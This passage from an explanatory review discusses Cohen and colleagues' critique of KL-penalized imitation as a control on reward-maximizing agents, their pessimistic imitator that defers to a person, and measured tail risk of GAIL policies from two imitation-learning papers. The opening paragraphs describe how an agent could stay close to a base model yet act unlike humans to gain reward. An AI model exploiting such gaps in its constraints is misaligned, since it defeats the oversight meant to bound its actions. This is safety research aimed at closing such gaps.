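The paper argues that fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations would contain such a silent teacher, which would put the agent more than 10 nats from the human data even while it stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral. This is a plausible guess, but nobody counted how often such conversations occur. Real text that already contains several empty lines may well continue with more of them, so the agent's small divergence from Mixtral could partly reflect Mixtral's accurate imitation of human text.

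Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiment didn't test the third step, since the silence was simple for reasons other than being optimal. They acknowledge too that no real system can run the idealized imitator, but reply that it represents extremely careful, open-minded reasoning and that its failure is a warning about systems that come closer to it. A trained network might still rule out simple behavior that an ideal reasoner would consider possible, so the theorem identifies a risk without showing how large it is in practice.

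They propose changing the imitator rather than the KL penalty. Limiting total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, would be worse than KL even with a perfect model of the demonstrators, because only reward-maximizing actions would gain probability. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one model predicts a 60/40 split between left and right and another predicts 50/50, the imitator goes left with probability 50% and right with probability 40%. In the remaining 10% of cases, it asks a person for help.

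If the true demonstrator policy is in that set, the pessimistic probabilities never exceed the true ones, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|B)\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P).$$

A limit on the first divergence then also limits the second, and the imitator cannot take an action that demonstrators never take. Its requests for help become rare over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But there is no practical way to compute this imitator for large models. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with an ensemble, though they hesitate to endorse this approach where failures could be catastrophic. They also expect any such constraint to make it harder for the agent to far outperform the demonstrators.

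### Measured tail risk of GAIL policies

A limit on single acts doesn't describe how bad an agent's worst runs are. *RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) measured this for GAIL with conditional value at risk, here the average cost of the worst 10% of runs. The table converts these costs to rewards. The paper's method, also called RAIL, modifies GAIL by adding a penalty on the worst runs, as scored by GAIL's classifier.

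| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −6.34 | −13.25 | −9.41 |
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

GAIL's worst 10% of runs were worse than the expert's on four of the five tasks. The exception was Walker, where the expert's worst runs were poor and GAIL's were better. Each figure comes from 50 runs, so the worst 10% is only five runs.

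Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) used the same GAIL code in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* and did not see such poor results. They found this unsurprising because the simulated tasks are deterministic, which leaves the policy as the only source of randomness. They added noise to the tasks and measured the worst 30% of runs, averaging over ten seeds and the last 100 policies of each training run.

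On Hopper, GAIL's average run earned 11% less than the expert's, and its worst runs earned 12% less. On Walker, the gaps were 14% and 17%. On these tasks, GAIL's worst runs therefore fell short of the expert's by only slightly more than its average runs did. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the average reward was also 11% lower, but the worst runs earned 109 against the expert's 294. The ten best of the last 100 policies earned 258 in their worst runs, so the tail risk depended heavily on when training stopped.

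Both studies used one expert policy per task, and neither measured cloning or a reverse-KL method. Their results therefore can't show how the divergences rank or what happens when demonstrators differ.

Lacotte and colleagues also prove that a close match between state-action distributions doesn't guarantee similar tail risk. If the Wasserstein distance between those distributions is $\delta$, the gap in the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs can be $\delta/\alpha$ or larger. If an extra cost falls entirely on the worst 10% of runs, for example, the average cost of those runs rises by ten times as much as the average over all runs.

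Pooling demonstrators can also shrink the tail. In the earlier example, 5% of drivers cut in at every junction, and a clone that observes only the current junction spreads the same number of cut-ins over all its trips. With 20 junctions per trip, the worst 5% of trips have 20 cut-ins each for the drivers but average 3.4 for the clone.
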